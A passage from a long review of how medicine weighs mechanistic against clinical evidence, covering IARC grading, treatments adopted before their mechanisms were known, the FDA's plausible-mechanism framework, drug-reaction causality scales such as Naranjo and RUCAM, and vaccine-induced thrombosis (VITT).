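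Williamson reports little disagreement among IARC's assessors of mechanistic studies, but describes the evidence for this as anecdotal. As precautions, IARC removes assessors with financial conflicts of interest, sometimes in the middle of a meeting, and does not let scientists evaluate their own studies. Williamson also cites a test in which researchers used both EBM+ and a method based on Bayes' theorem to judge whether the antibiotic amoxicillin causes DRESS, a rare and severe drug reaction. With both methods, they concluded that mechanistic evidence supported the claim but did not establish it. This is mildly encouraging, but the same team applied both methods, so the test doesn't show whether independent teams would agree.

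### Whether the verdicts are more accurate

Nobody seems to have shown that grading mechanistic evidence makes reviewers right more often, and this is the most important gap. Williamson argues that grading should help, because mechanistic and clinical studies make up for each other's weaknesses. He also points out that governments rely on IARC's evaluations, but governments can rely on evaluations that are wrong. The thousand evaluations completed are evidence that the method is workable, not that it is accurate.

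One way to find out would be to grade the mechanisms of many treatments just before the results of their large trials come out, then see whether treatments with higher grades succeed more often. The Covid-19 pandemic was a good opportunity, since doctors were testing many existing drugs at once. Researchers could also use IARC's records to check how often later human studies confirmed its decisions to move agents to a higher category on mechanistic evidence.

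Even without such a test, there is a reasonable argument for writing the grades down. Williamson observed meetings at IARC, at the British medicines regulator MHRA, and at NICE, a British body that issues treatment guidelines. He says panels deciding whether to approve treatments typically look at the trials and then discuss mechanisms informally, relying on what their members happen to know. If mechanisms influence the decision anyway, outsiders can check a written grade more easily than an informal discussion.

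### Who uses it

As of 2026, IARC is the clearest example of an official body that grades mechanistic evidence and combines it with human studies by explicit rules, though it uses its own rules rather than the EBM+ procedure. Neither the FDA's one-trial default nor the German Nutrition Society's rule on implausible associations amounts to that procedure either. NICE cited only clinical studies when it recommended interferon and ribavirin for hepatitis C in 2010, and the Oxford table still ranked mechanism-based reasoning lowest in 2021. The handbook bases one checklist on NICE's working methods and describes all its checklists as beta versions. People connected with EBM+ have made most of the published attempts to apply the full procedure.

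## Using a treatment when its mechanism is unknown or its trials are missing

Doctors adopted several common treatments with little or no laboratory evidence of how they worked, and some are still not fully explained.

| Treatment | In use from | What researchers have learned about its mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Ether and later general anaesthetics | 1846 | By about 1900, that the more easily an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the stronger it is. Since the 1980s, that anaesthetics act on proteins in nerve cells. How this produces unconsciousness is still in dispute |
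| Aspirin | 1899 | In 1971, that it blocks the production of prostaglandins |
| Lithium for mania | 1949 | That it affects several enzymes in the brain, but not which of them matters |
| Hydralazine for high blood pressure | Early 1950s | That it relaxes the arteries. In 2025, a likely molecular target |
| Deep brain stimulation | 1987 | Which brain circuit to stimulate, but not exactly what the current does there |

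### Aspirin and the harm that experience missed

When Bayer began selling aspirin, doctors already used related drugs. Thomas Maclagan had reported in 1876 that salicin, a compound from willow bark, relieved rheumatic fever. Doctors soon learned what dose of aspirin eased pain and fever, that too much caused ringing in the ears, and that it could upset the stomach, but they didn't know why it had these effects. Pain usually eased soon after a dose, and patients could check this again with each new headache. Such experience can't separate the drug's effect from a placebo's. Researchers did that only in the controlled trials of the mid-20th century.

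Prostaglandins contribute to pain, fever and swelling, and help protect the stomach lining. John Vane's discovery that aspirin blocks them therefore explained both the drug's benefits and the stomach trouble it causes, 72 years after it went on sale. Hardly anyone needed this discovery to be convinced that aspirin relieves headaches. It was more useful for new questions, because it also explained why aspirin makes blood clot less easily. Even so, it took a trial to show that this effect saves lives. The ISIS-2 trial, published in 1988, included 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. Within five weeks, 9.4% of those on aspirin and 11.8% of those on placebo had died of heart attacks, strokes or similar causes.

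People had used aspirin for decades before studies first linked it to Reye's syndrome around 1980. In this rare illness, which Douglas Reye described in 1963, a child recovering from flu or chickenpox develops brain swelling and liver damage. Eugene Hurwitz and colleagues reported in 1987 that 96% of the affected children they studied had taken aspirin or a related drug during the preceding illness, compared with 38% of similar children who did not develop the syndrome. Reported US cases fell from 555 in 1980 to 36 or fewer a year from 1987, after officials had warned parents.

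The syndrome is so rare that doctors took a long time to link it to aspirin. Suppose aspirin causes it in 1 of every 25,000 feverish children who take the drug (an invented figure). A doctor who gives aspirin to 500 such children a year would expect to see one case in 50 years, and would naturally blame the virus. Even a register of 25,000 treated children would have a 37% chance of containing no cases.

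Knowing the mechanism doesn't prevent such delays. Vane's work eventually led to rofecoxib (Vioxx), which chemists designed to block the enzyme behind pain and swelling without blocking the one that protects the stomach. Merck launched it in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, when a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among the patients taking it. Researchers had reported in 1999 that drugs of this type reduce prostacyclin, a substance that helps prevent clots. This suggested a risk but did not show how many patients the drug would harm.

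### Lithium, anaesthetics and hydralazine

Lithium came into psychiatry through a mistaken theory. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a toxic substance in the body caused mania. He injected guinea pigs with uric acid, using its lithium salt because that dissolved well. The animals became unusually calm, perhaps because the lithium was poisoning them. Cade then gave lithium to ten patients with mania and reported in 1949 that all of them improved.

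Results from ten patients without a comparison group were weak evidence, since mania comes and goes by itself. In 1970, Poul Christian Baastrup and colleagues provided better evidence. They took 84 women already doing well on lithium and secretly switched 39 of them to a placebo. Within five months, 21 of the 39 had relapsed, but none of the 45 still on lithium had. If lithium made no difference, the chance of all 21 relapses falling in the placebo group would be less than one in 100 million. Stopping lithium suddenly may itself provoke a relapse, which weakens this evidence, but later placebo-controlled trials also found that lithium prevents relapses.

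Doctors can use lithium safely because they can measure it in the blood. They usually aim for about 0.6 to 1.0 millimoles per litre, and poisoning can begin at around 1.5. One of Cade's first patients died of lithium poisoning before this monitoring was available. But blood tests protect only against harms that doctors have already linked to a particular blood level. Doctors only recognised in the 1960s and 1970s that years of treatment could also damage the thyroid and kidneys.

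General anaesthesia hardly needed a trial. Surgery was normally agonising when William Morton gave ether to a surgical patient in Boston in October 1846, and nothing else could explain why patients slept through operations and woke when the vapour stopped. Anaesthetists could also adjust the dose minute by minute.

Anaesthetists did need to know how an anaesthetic could kill. In January 1848 Hannah Greener, aged 15, died under chloroform while a doctor was removing her toenail. For the next 60 years doctors argued about whether chloroform killed by stopping the breathing or the heart. A commission in Hyderabad blamed the breathing in 1889, which implied that anaesthetists could safely ignore the pulse. In 1911 Goodman Levy showed in cats that even light chloroform anaesthesia could set off a fatal heart rhythm. So monitoring could replace knowledge of how chloroform produced its benefit,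 but not of how it caused harm, because anaesthetists didn't know what to watch.

Hydralazine is a better example of managing a harm without understanding it. Some patients who take it develop a lupus-like illness. Cameron and Ramsay reported in 1984 that over three years the illness developed in none of their patients on 50 milligrams a day, 5.4% of those on 100 and 10.4% of those on 200. Such a steep gradient gives doctors a reason to keep the dose low, whatever the mechanism is.

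In 2025 Megan Matthews's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania reported that hydralazine blocks ADO, an enzyme that helps cells respond to a lack of oxygen. When ADO is blocked, proteins that reduce calcium signals in the artery wall build up, so the muscle there relaxes. The discovery gives doctors no more reason to believe that the drug lowers blood pressure, but it suggests a new use. The same enzyme helps some brain tumours to grow, and in the laboratory hydralazine stopped tumour cells from dividing. The claim that the drug helps patients with these tumours needs its own trials.

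### Deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon implants electrodes that deliver rapid electrical pulses to a small part of the brain. Alim-Louis Benabid, a surgeon in Grenoble, developed the modern form in 1987 after noticing that the pulses stopped a patient's tremor. Surgeons had previously treated tremor by destroying a little tissue in the same area, so many researchers assumed that the current silenced that area. Later recordings suggested that the current instead activates the fibres leading out of it, and may work by disrupting abnormal rhythms.

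In 2009, Frances Weaver and colleagues reported a trial of 255 patients with Parkinson's disease. After six months, patients with brain stimulators had gained an average of 4.6 hours of good movement a day, while those on the best drug treatment had gained none. About 40% of the stimulator group had a serious adverse event, compared with 11% of the drug group. Doctors can also test the treatment in a single patient by switching off the current, because the tremor often returns within minutes.

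Howick uses deep brain stimulation to argue against the Russo-Williamson thesis, but he leaves out some relevant history. In 1990 researchers showed that destroying the subthalamic nucleus, now a common target for the electrodes, relieved Parkinson's-like symptoms in monkeys. So there was good evidence about where to intervene, although not about what the current did.

Similar reasoning about circuits led surgeons to try stimulation for severe depression, and the first patients seemed to do well. But Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues then implanted electrodes in 90 patients and left the current off in a third of them. After six months, 20% of the stimulated patients and 17% of the others had responded. Both diseases had a plausible circuit, but controlled trials confirmed that stimulation worked for only one of them.

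### How many drugs have unknown mechanisms

In 2012, Elisabet Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues cited estimates that 7% of approved drugs have no known primary target and that up to 18% lack a well-defined mechanism of action. These figures depend on how detailed an explanation must be to count as a mechanism. Aspirin's mechanism would count as known, but that of an anaesthetic with a known target might not if the explanation has to show how the drug causes unconsciousness.

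The estimates may also be too low, because some accepted targets are wrong. In 2019 Ann Lin and colleagues studied several cancer drugs then in clinical trials, using gene editing to remove each drug's supposed target from cancer cells. The drugs killed the cells just as well without the target. These drugs were experimental, so the result doesn't show how often the recorded targets of approved drugs are wrong.

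US law has required evidence of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" since 1962, but it doesn't require a known mechanism. Under the FDA's labelling rules, companies must summarise what is known about the mechanism or say that it is unknown. European product information likewise gives the mechanism only if it is known. Mechanistic evidence can still help a company show effectiveness when it has only one trial. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA's June 2026 draft lists it among several kinds of confirming evidence, including early clinical data and results from other drugs in the same class.

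### Whether these treatments refute the thesis

These histories refute any rule that doctors must know how a treatment works before accepting that it works. The Russo-Williamson thesis requires them only to establish that some mechanism exists, and its defenders reply that doctors in these cases lacked only the details of the mechanism.

The reply is convincing for ether and for deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease. Nobody could doubt that ether acted on patients somehow after watching them lose consciousness as they inhaled it and wake when it was withdrawn. The reply also works for lithium, because in 1949 Cade had established neither a correlation nor a mechanism, and by the 1970s the trials supported both. In each case, once the correlation was established, doctors could not reasonably doubt that some mechanism lay behind it.

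But this doesn't help the thesis much against Howick. Doctors inferred that a mechanism existed from the same trials, dose-response patterns and repeated tests that showed the treatment worked, so both sides can accept the whole history. To support the thesis, we would need an example of a treatment that passed excellent trials, that reviewers rejected only because they had no separate evidence of a mechanism, and that later proved useless. Homeopathy doesn't qualify, since its large trials were unconvincing and chemistry gives positive reasons to think no mechanism exists.

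### A clear mechanism and almost no patients

For some genetic diseases, by contrast, researchers know exactly what is wrong but may have only one patient to treat. KJ Muldoon was born with CPS1 deficiency, which prevents the liver from clearing ammonia from the blood. He became so ill that doctors listed him for a liver transplant. Researchers designed a gene-editing treatment for his mutation, and the FDA allowed its use after a one-week review, according to the Oligonucleotide Therapeutics Society's *FDA's Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies* (2026). After treatment in 2025, he could eat more protein and needed less medication to control his ammonia, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *FDA says it wants individualized medicines. Can we get there?*

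Allowing the treatment was a decision to act, and the danger to KJ was reason enough for it. Approving such treatments for sale requires more evidence. Prasad and Makary (2025), in *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway*, proposed a way to provide that evidence, and the FDA followed with draft guidance in February 2026. FDA staff now describe the plan as a framework for using the existing approval routes, rather than as the new pathway in the article's title. BioSpace's *Post-Makary, new rare disease framework faces fresh uncertainty* lists the framework's seven elements, which the table sorts by what they mainly support.

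| Element of the framework | Mainly supports |
|---|---|
| A severe disease with too few patients for a randomised trial | Neither (it limits who can use the framework) |
| A well-understood abnormality behind the disease | Mechanism |
| A treatment that acts on the abnormality, or on a closely related or compensating process | Mechanism |
| Confirmation that the treatment reached or edited its target | Mechanism |
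| Good records of how the disease develops without treatment | Correlation |
| Clinical evidence of effectiveness and safety from the few available patients | Correlation |
| Improved outcomes | Correlation |

The framework therefore requires both kinds of evidence in the Russo-Williamson thesis. It relaxes the usual standard for evidence of a correlation but requires more than a plausible mechanism. Teresa Buracchio, who heads the FDA's neuroscience office, called the mechanisms "very plausible, or maybe even probable". The last element is essential because, as the arrhythmia trial showed, confirming that a treatment hits its target is not enough. The draft allows one exception. According to HHS, the US health department, a biomarker such as a blood test can stand in for improved health if researchers have established that it predicts clinical benefit.

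Records of untreated patients can take the place of a control group, but they do this better when the disease is more predictable. Suppose 95% of untreated children get worse within a year, and three treated children all stay well. If the treatment did nothing, the chance of this would be 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If only half of untreated children get worse, the chance would be 1 in 8. Both figures assume that the treated children were not healthier to begin with. About half of babies with severe CPS1 deficiency die in early infancy, so KJ's survival alone is weak evidence that the treatment worked. The change in his diet and medication is better evidence, though a baby's needs change with age anyway. Becaris Publishing's *FDA proposes plausible mechanism framework* explains that the February draft recommends observing patients for a period before treatment. This makes such a change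 easier to interpret.

KJ's case also shows how hard it can be to confirm that a treatment has hit its target. His doctors judged a liver biopsy too risky, so they had to infer from his improvement that the edit had worked. That improvement is already the evidence that the treatment helped, so it can't also count as independent confirmation of the mechanism.

### Criticisms and present status

Patient groups told the FDA that requiring good records of the untreated disease could exclude many rare conditions, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *US FDA's plausible mechanism framework may exclude patients it aims to help*. They also want the framework to cover treatments that only slow a disease. Their concern is understandable, but results from a handful of patients provide the weakest evidence in these cases. Collecting records internationally, as the pharmacoepidemiology society ISPE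 (2026) suggests, would be better than dropping the requirement.

Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe of the University of Pennsylvania worry that the framework could be applied too widely. In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), they support it for mutations found in one or a few people. But they point out that Prasad and Makary's article also proposed it for common diseases with unmet need, and that a senior official said the FDA would not limit it to ultra-rare ones. They are right to object, because the justification for skipping a randomised trial is that there are too few patients to run one, and common diseases have enough.

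Barry Coller, a medical researcher, has compared individual gene editing to the work of surgeons, who adapt each operation to the patient's defect. BioSpace's *Gene therapy leaders aim to help more Baby KJs* describes his example of heart valve repair. The comparison helps explain how treatments can vary, but a surgeon can usually check a repaired valve directly, while doctors can't easily see whether an edit has worked throughout the liver or changed the wrong gene.

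In October 2026 the FDA issued a second draft, which relies even more heavily on mechanisms. MichBio's *One BLA, Multiple Variants* explains that a company could get approval for one gene-editing product and then add versions for other mutations in the same gene. If a new version stayed within limits agreed in advance, the FDA would treat it as a manufacturing change. Earlier clinical results and laboratory tests could then support it without a new trial, but the company would still have to test each version for unintended edits.

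This is reasonable when only the short guide sequence that directs the edit changes, since most of the mechanism stays the same. But treatments that share a component can also share its dangers. After three patients died who had received therapies using the same virus to carry genes into cells, the FDA withdrew a designation meant to speed up the review of related Sarepta products.

Prasad left the FDA a few days before its workshop on the framework in early May 2026, and Makary left soon afterwards, but work continued under acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas. The February guidance was still a draft in June, and comments on the October draft closed on 27 November. Neither draft is binding. If the FDA adopts the second one, it could test its reasoning by having companies record what they expect each new version of a treatment to do and then compare this with what happens to every patient who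 receives it.

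## Judging whether a drug caused one patient's reaction

Following every patient who receives a treatment helps only if somebody can tell which of their later illnesses the treatment caused. A finding about patients in general doesn't settle this for one patient. In an invented example, 3 in 100 people who take an antibiotic get a rash within four weeks, compared with 1 in 100 similar people who don't. The drug would then have caused about two of every three rashes among the people who took it. A doctor who knows only that a patient took the antibiotic and got a rash can put the probability that the drug caused it at about 67%.

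To do better, the doctor has to look at the patient. A rash that began before the first dose can't be due to the drug. If a rash fades when the patient stops the drug, that is weak evidence that the drug caused it, because most rashes fade eventually. If it comes back when the patient restarts the drug, the evidence is much stronger. But doctors rarely try this after a serious reaction, since the second one might kill the patient. They can also look for other causes, such as an infection, and order tests.

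In 2008 Taofikat Agbabiaka and colleagues counted 34 methods for judging whether a drug caused a patient's reaction. Some rely on expert judgement, some on scored questions and some on probability calculations.

### The Naranjo scale

*A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) contains the best-known list of scored questions. The points below follow LiverTox, the US National Institutes of Health's online reference on drug-induced liver injury. An answer of "don't know" always scores 0.

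| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Have earlier reports conclusively described this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| 3. Did it improve after the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antagonist? | +1 | 0 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| 5. Could something else have caused it on its own? | −1 | +2 |
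| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| 7. Did the blood or another fluid contain a toxic concentration of the drug? | +1 | 0 |
| 8. Did it get worse at a higher dose, or better at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to this drug or a similar one before? | +1 | 0 |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

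Suppose a woman gets a rash on the eighth day of the antibiotic. She stops taking it and the rash fades within four days, before any doctor or nurse has seen it. Textbooks list the reaction (+1), the timing fits (+2), she recovered after stopping the drug (+1), and her doctor has looked thoroughly for other causes and found none (+2). The total is 6, so the drug "probably" caused her rash.

She needs three more points for "definite". If a nurse had recorded the rash (+1) and it had returned when she took the antibiotic again (+2), the total would be 9. She could also reach 9 without restarting the drug, with any three of the one-point answers to questions 6 to 10.

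According to LiverTox, the instructions also let an assessor answer "yes" to question 4 without restarting the drug if the link is well known and restarting would be unsafe or unethical. The woman could then get two points under question 4 for the same textbook evidence that gave her one point under question 1. This would count a general finding twice and treat it as a fact about her. With a nurse's note, her case would be rated "definite", although nobody had tested what happens when she takes the drug again.

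Adding up points can also produce absurd results. An event that began before the first dose loses a point for timing, but earlier reports of the reaction and recovery after stopping the drug would bring the total to 1, which is rated "possible".

Most of the points are for difference-making evidence, and no question is about how the drug could have caused the reaction. Question 3 comes closest. If naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, wakes a patient who became drowsy on morphine, this is good evidence that the morphine was acting through those receptors. Waking after naloxone scores one point, the same as getting better after stopping the drug. Question 10 covers only whether the event was confirmed to have happened.

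### Judgement instead of points

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden analyses reports of suspected drug reactions from around the world. Its *Clinical assessment* explains that the Centre uses Bradford Hill's viewpoints for a series of cases and a different system, developed with the World Health Organization (WHO), for single reports. In the system for single reports, the assessor chooses the category that fits best.

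| Category | Timing | Other explanations | After stopping the drug | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Disease and other drugs can't explain the event | Response makes pharmacological or pathological sense | A specific disorder or recognised drug effect; recurrence on restarting, if necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely | Response is clinically reasonable | None |
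| Possible | Reasonable | Disease or other drugs could also explain it | Information may be missing or unclear | None |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Disease or other drugs offer plausible explanations | – | None |

Two more categories cover reports that need more data and reports that nobody can assess.

The woman's rash would be "probable" here as well. It would be unlikely to be rated "certain", because many things cause rashes. Grey baby syndrome, by contrast, is specific enough to indicate its cause. Newborns can't clear the antibiotic chloramphenicol properly, so it builds up until their skin turns grey and their circulation fails. An assessor who knows this mechanism can take it into account here, but not when using the Naranjo scale. But two assessors may disagree about what makes pharmacological sense, and the system has no rule to settle the disagreement.

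### Scales for liver injury

LiverTox describes the Naranjo scale as being of limited use for liver injury. The scale doesn't specify how soon the injury should begin, how fast the patient should recover or which other diagnoses to exclude. It also gives a point for toxic drug levels, which rarely help in assessing unpredictable liver reactions.

RUCAM, which Gaby Danan and Christian Benichou published in 1993, specifies these details. For damage to liver cells, for example, a case gets 2 points if the damage began 5 to 90 days after the patient started the drug, and 1 if it began earlier or later. It gets 3 points if the excess of a liver enzyme in the blood falls by at least half within 8 days of stopping the drug, and 2 if this takes up to 30 days. It can also gain 2 points if tests exclude other causes, or lose 3 if another cause is highly likely. A total of 9 or more means the drug is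 a "highly probable" cause.

Danan and Rolf Teschke updated the scale in 2016 and added hepatitis E to the infections that assessors should exclude. In 2022 Paul Hayashi and colleagues revised it more extensively as RECAM, a computerized version that no longer gives points for the patient's age or drinking. These changes make the scales more precise about timing and other possible causes, but assessors still don't have to identify a mechanism.

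### Bayesian methods

A Bayesian method starts with the odds from the general finding and multiplies them by the strength of each further piece of evidence. For the woman with the rash, the general finding gives odds of 2 to 1 that the drug caused it. This figure and the others below are invented.

| Evidence | How often, if the drug caused the rash | How often, if something else did | Odds after this evidence |
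|---|---|---|---|
| General finding | – | – | 2 to 1 |
| Rash began in the second week | 60% | 25% | 4.8 to 1 |
| Rash faded within four days of stopping | 80% | 40% | 9.6 to 1 |
| Blood test shows an immune reaction to the antibiotic | 70% | 2% | 336 to 1 |

The blood test raises the probability that the drug caused the rash from about 91% to over 99%. On the Naranjo scale, the same test would add at most one point under question 10, for a total of 7, and the case would stay "probable". Evidence of a mechanism can therefore deserve far more weight than the scale gives it, if such evidence is common in reactions the drug caused and rare in others.

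This is the most logical of the methods, and Naranjo later worked on a version of it. But assessors seldom know the percentages, and guessing them can make the answer look more exact than it is. Assessors can also multiply the percentages only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the cause, which is doubtful when, for example, rashes that start late also tend to fade late.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

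Researchers usually test these methods by checking whether different assessors reach the same verdict. Some agreement occurs by chance, so they also report kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two assessors agree on 83% of cases and would agree on 45% by chance, kappa is (0.83 − 0.45) ÷ (1 − 0.45), or 0.69. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

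| Assessors and cases | Method | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six assessors, 63 published cases (Naranjo and colleagues) | Definitions of "probable" and so on, without points | 41–57% | 0.21–0.37 |
| The same | Naranjo scale | 83–92% | 0.69–0.86 |
| Two assessors, 225 suspected liver injuries in Spain (2008, cited by LiverTox) | Naranjo scale | 45% | 0.17 |
| The same | RUCAM | 72% | 0.71 |

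The scale did much better in its developers' study than in the Spanish one. Question 5, on alternative causes, led to the most disagreement in the developers' study, and suspected liver injuries can have many alternative causes. The developers had also taken their cases from journals, which may describe patients more fully than ordinary records do. A newer method, the Liverpool tool, also showed high agreement when its own developers used it. So in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017) had four other assessors compare it with the WHO-Uppsala system on 48 drug-event pairs.

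The choice of method can also change the verdict. Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017) describe this as a known problem in *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*. To look for the most consistent method, they had four judges apply ten algorithms to the same 44 hospital cases. But the most consistent method may not be the most accurate, since assessors who blamed the drug whenever an illness followed it would always agree with each other but would often be wrong.

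Naranjo and colleagues acknowledged that their assessors "could also all be wrong", and that there was no definite standard to check them against. They compared the assessors' verdicts with the consensus of three experts and found 79% to 84% agreement. All three experts had helped develop the scale, so the comparison was not an independent check.

A better test compares the scores with evidence that the assessors didn't use. Um, Abuzgaia and Rieder compared the Naranjo scale and the Liverpool tool with laboratory and other objective findings in 529 patients' charts. But question 10 of the Naranjo scale gives a point for objective evidence. If the same finding counts towards both the score and the standard used to check it, the scale will look more accurate than it is.

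### Vaccine reactions

A vaccine can't be stopped after the injection, so assessors can't check whether the reaction subsides when the patient stops receiving it. WHO has a separate procedure for vaccines. As Tozzi (2013) describes it, the assessor first confirms the diagnosis and which vaccines the patient received, then completes a checklist and follows a decision tree to classify the event as consistent with a causal link to the vaccine, inconsistent with one, indeterminate or unclassifiable.

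The checklist in WHO's *Causality assessment of an adverse event following immunization (AEFI)* (2019) covers other causes, known links and timing. It also includes a question about the general claim (whether it is biologically plausible that the vaccine could cause the event) and one about the single case (whether a specific test showed the vaccine's role in this patient).

*Revised World Health Organization (WHO)'s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization*, a critique of the procedure, argues that WHO defines plausibility too narrowly. It says the manual accepts a mechanism only if the patient's symptoms or test results resemble the effects of the infection or antigen concerned. That would exclude a new kind of harm caused by another vaccine ingredient, and the objection seems right.

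WHO reports that a 2017 study in India and Zimbabwe found "realistic agreement" between assessors using the procedure. Without a kappa or a percentage, that finding is hard to compare with results for other methods.

### Clotting after adenovirus-vector vaccines

In March 2021 doctors in several European countries reported unusual blood clots, often in the veins of the brain, in people who had recently received the Oxford–AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine, ChAdOx1, which uses a modified chimpanzee adenovirus. The patients had clots despite having few platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. *Thrombosis and thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccination* (2021) describes five cases among more than 130,000 vaccinated people in Norway. All five patients were health workers, aged 32 to 54, who fell ill 7 to 10 days after their first dose.

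All five had high levels of antibodies to platelet factor 4 (PF4), a protein that platelets release. Doctors already knew of such antibodies from a rare reaction to heparin, a drug that prevents clots, but none of the five had received heparin. The antibodies and PF4 form complexes that activate platelets, which causes clots and lowers the platelet count. The antibodies were a mechanism marker, a sign in the patient of one step by which the vaccine could have caused the illness. Doctors named the illness vaccine-induced immune thrombocytopenia and thrombosis (VITT).

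The Naranjo scale would have given this evidence little weight. The five patients get 2 points for timing, 2 if their doctors had excluded other causes, and 1 for laboratory confirmation. That totals 5, which makes their cases "probable". The antibodies don't add a point, because a low platelet count already counts as objective evidence. Once researchers had published conclusive reports, a similar patient would get 6, or 8 with the generous rule about restarting the drug. A typical case after a first dose could therefore never be "definite", which requires at least 9.

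A panel of British specialists wrote a case definition that does use the antibodies. Pavord, Scully and Hunt (2021), in *Clinical features of vaccine-induced immune thrombocytopenia and thrombosis*, list five criteria:

- Symptoms began 5 to 30 days after vaccination, or up to 42 days if the only clots were in the deep veins or the lungs.
- The patient had a clot.
- The platelet count was below 150,000 per cubic millimetre.
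- D-dimer, a fragment that clots leave as they break down, was above 4,000 units (normal is below 500).
- A laboratory test called an ELISA found antibodies to PF4.

A patient who met all five criteria had definite VITT. The panel assessed 294 patients and judged 170 to be definite cases, 50 probable, 17 possible and 57 unlikely. Seven of the unlikely cases probably had another cause, either cancer or a swollen artery in the abdomen. Of the 220 patients with definite or probable VITT, 49 died.

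The test found antibodies in 198 of these 220 patients and was negative in six. The other 16 were never tested, because they died first or fell ill before doctors knew to look for the antibodies. A positive result helped patients qualify as cases, so the 97% positive rate among those tested doesn't show that the test detects 97% of true cases.

Healthy vaccinated people can have the antibodies too. Pavord and colleagues cite a study that found them in 6 of 492 Norwegian health workers (1.2%), all with normal platelet counts. *High Prevalence of Anti-PF4 Antibodies Following ChAdOx1 nCov-19 (AZD1222) Vaccination* reports them in 29 of 43 people without clots (67%), but the levels were low and the antibodies did not activate platelets.

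Suppose that 200 vaccinated patients have clots and low platelets, that the vaccine caused half of these cases, and that the antibody test detects 95 of those 100. If 1.2% of the other patients also test positive, there is about one false positive, and 99% of the positive results are correct. If the laboratory counts weak results as positive and 67% of the other patients test positive, only 59% of the positive results are correct. The test can establish whether the vaccine caused a patient's reaction only if the laboratory distinguishes strong results from weak ones.

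A functional test, which checks whether the patient's antibodies activate platelets, is more informative. Preece, Pathak and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anti‐PF4 disorders* how it can separate VITT from the reaction to heparin. VITT antibodies activate platelets strongly when the laboratory adds PF4, but weakly or not at all when it adds heparin. Antibodies from the heparin reaction activate platelets in both cases. Only specialised laboratories can run the test.

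### When the definition and the mechanism disagree

Ker, Ghataure and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of vaccine-induced immune thrombosis and thrombocytopenia*, examined 42 reported cases after vaccines that contain no adenovirus, mostly the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19. Of these, 38 were "definite" under a broad definition based on clots, low platelets and timing, but only five were under the definitions that include the antibodies. The reviewers found none of the five wholly convincing.

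One of these patients became ill after a third dose of the Pfizer vaccine. *Severe Thrombocytopenia, Thrombosis and Anti-PF4 Antibody after Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 mRNA Vaccine Booster* reports that the patient met all five criteria but had a negative functional test. A treatment the doctors had given the day before might have hidden a positive result, so they called the case "possible".

The reviewers were more impressed by two cases that were only "probable" under the definitions. In one, a 42-year-old woman fell ill 32 days after a Moderna booster, two days too late to be "definite". In the other, the laboratory reported D-dimer only as "above 3,200", so nobody could tell whether it exceeded 4,000. Ker and colleagues were right not to let such details decide the question, but the woman had also received two doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine before her booster. After billions of doses of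 other vaccines, a few such illnesses would probably follow vaccination by coincidence. The reviewers conclude that VITT after these vaccines is extremely rare or doesn't exist.

### What researchers later learned about the mechanism

In 2021 nobody knew why a vaccine would make people produce antibodies against their own PF4. One theory was that PF4 stuck to the outside of the adenovirus and the immune system attacked the combination. Wang, Schönborn and colleagues (2026), in *Adenoviral Inciting Antigen and Somatic Hypermutation in VITT*, found evidence for a different explanation:

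1. The patient's immune system makes antibodies against protein VII, which lies inside the adenovirus. The speed of the illness suggests that an earlier adenovirus infection has usually prepared it to do so.
2. As the antibody-producing cells multiply, a mutation in one of them changes a single building block of the antibody from a positive to a negative charge.
3. The altered antibody binds strongly to PF4, part of which resembles protein VII.
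4. The antibody and PF4 form complexes that activate platelets.

The researchers found this mutation in the antibodies of all 21 patients they examined. When they gave mice a copy of one patient's antibody, 13 of 15 developed clots. When they reversed only the mutation, 3 of 12 did. This is strong evidence that the mutation contributes to clotting, though the researchers can't exclude other factors.

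Of 100 patients, 99 had also inherited a particular version of an antibody gene, compared with 20% to 60% of people in general, depending on ethnicity. For a patient from a population where 60% have this version, finding it multiplies the odds of VITT by only about 1.7 (0.99 ÷ 0.60), but not finding it divides them by about 40 (0.40 ÷ 0.01). A genetic test would therefore be much better at ruling VITT out than at confirming it.

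Even the mutated antibody doesn't prove that a vaccine was responsible. *Human Adenovirus B3 Induced VITT* (Irsara, Benainouna et al., 2026) describes a 12-year-old boy who developed the same illness about a week after the first symptoms of a respiratory infection. His antibodies had the same mutation, and his doctors found a common human adenovirus in a swab from his nose and throat. If a patient had both a vaccination and a cold in the preceding weeks, the antibody would suggest that an adenovirus started the illness, but not whether it came from the vaccine or the cold. A swab might help, but if it contained an adenovirus, the doctors would have to go back to the timing of each exposure and how often each one causes VITT.

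## Applying a causal finding to a different population

A doctor who uses a general finding to judge one patient's reaction is usually relying on a study of other people. Trials sometimes exclude up to 90% of potentially eligible patients, according to *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013). The paper gives the example of benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug that worked in trials of people aged 18 to 65 but killed a significant number of elderly patients once doctors began prescribing it routinely.

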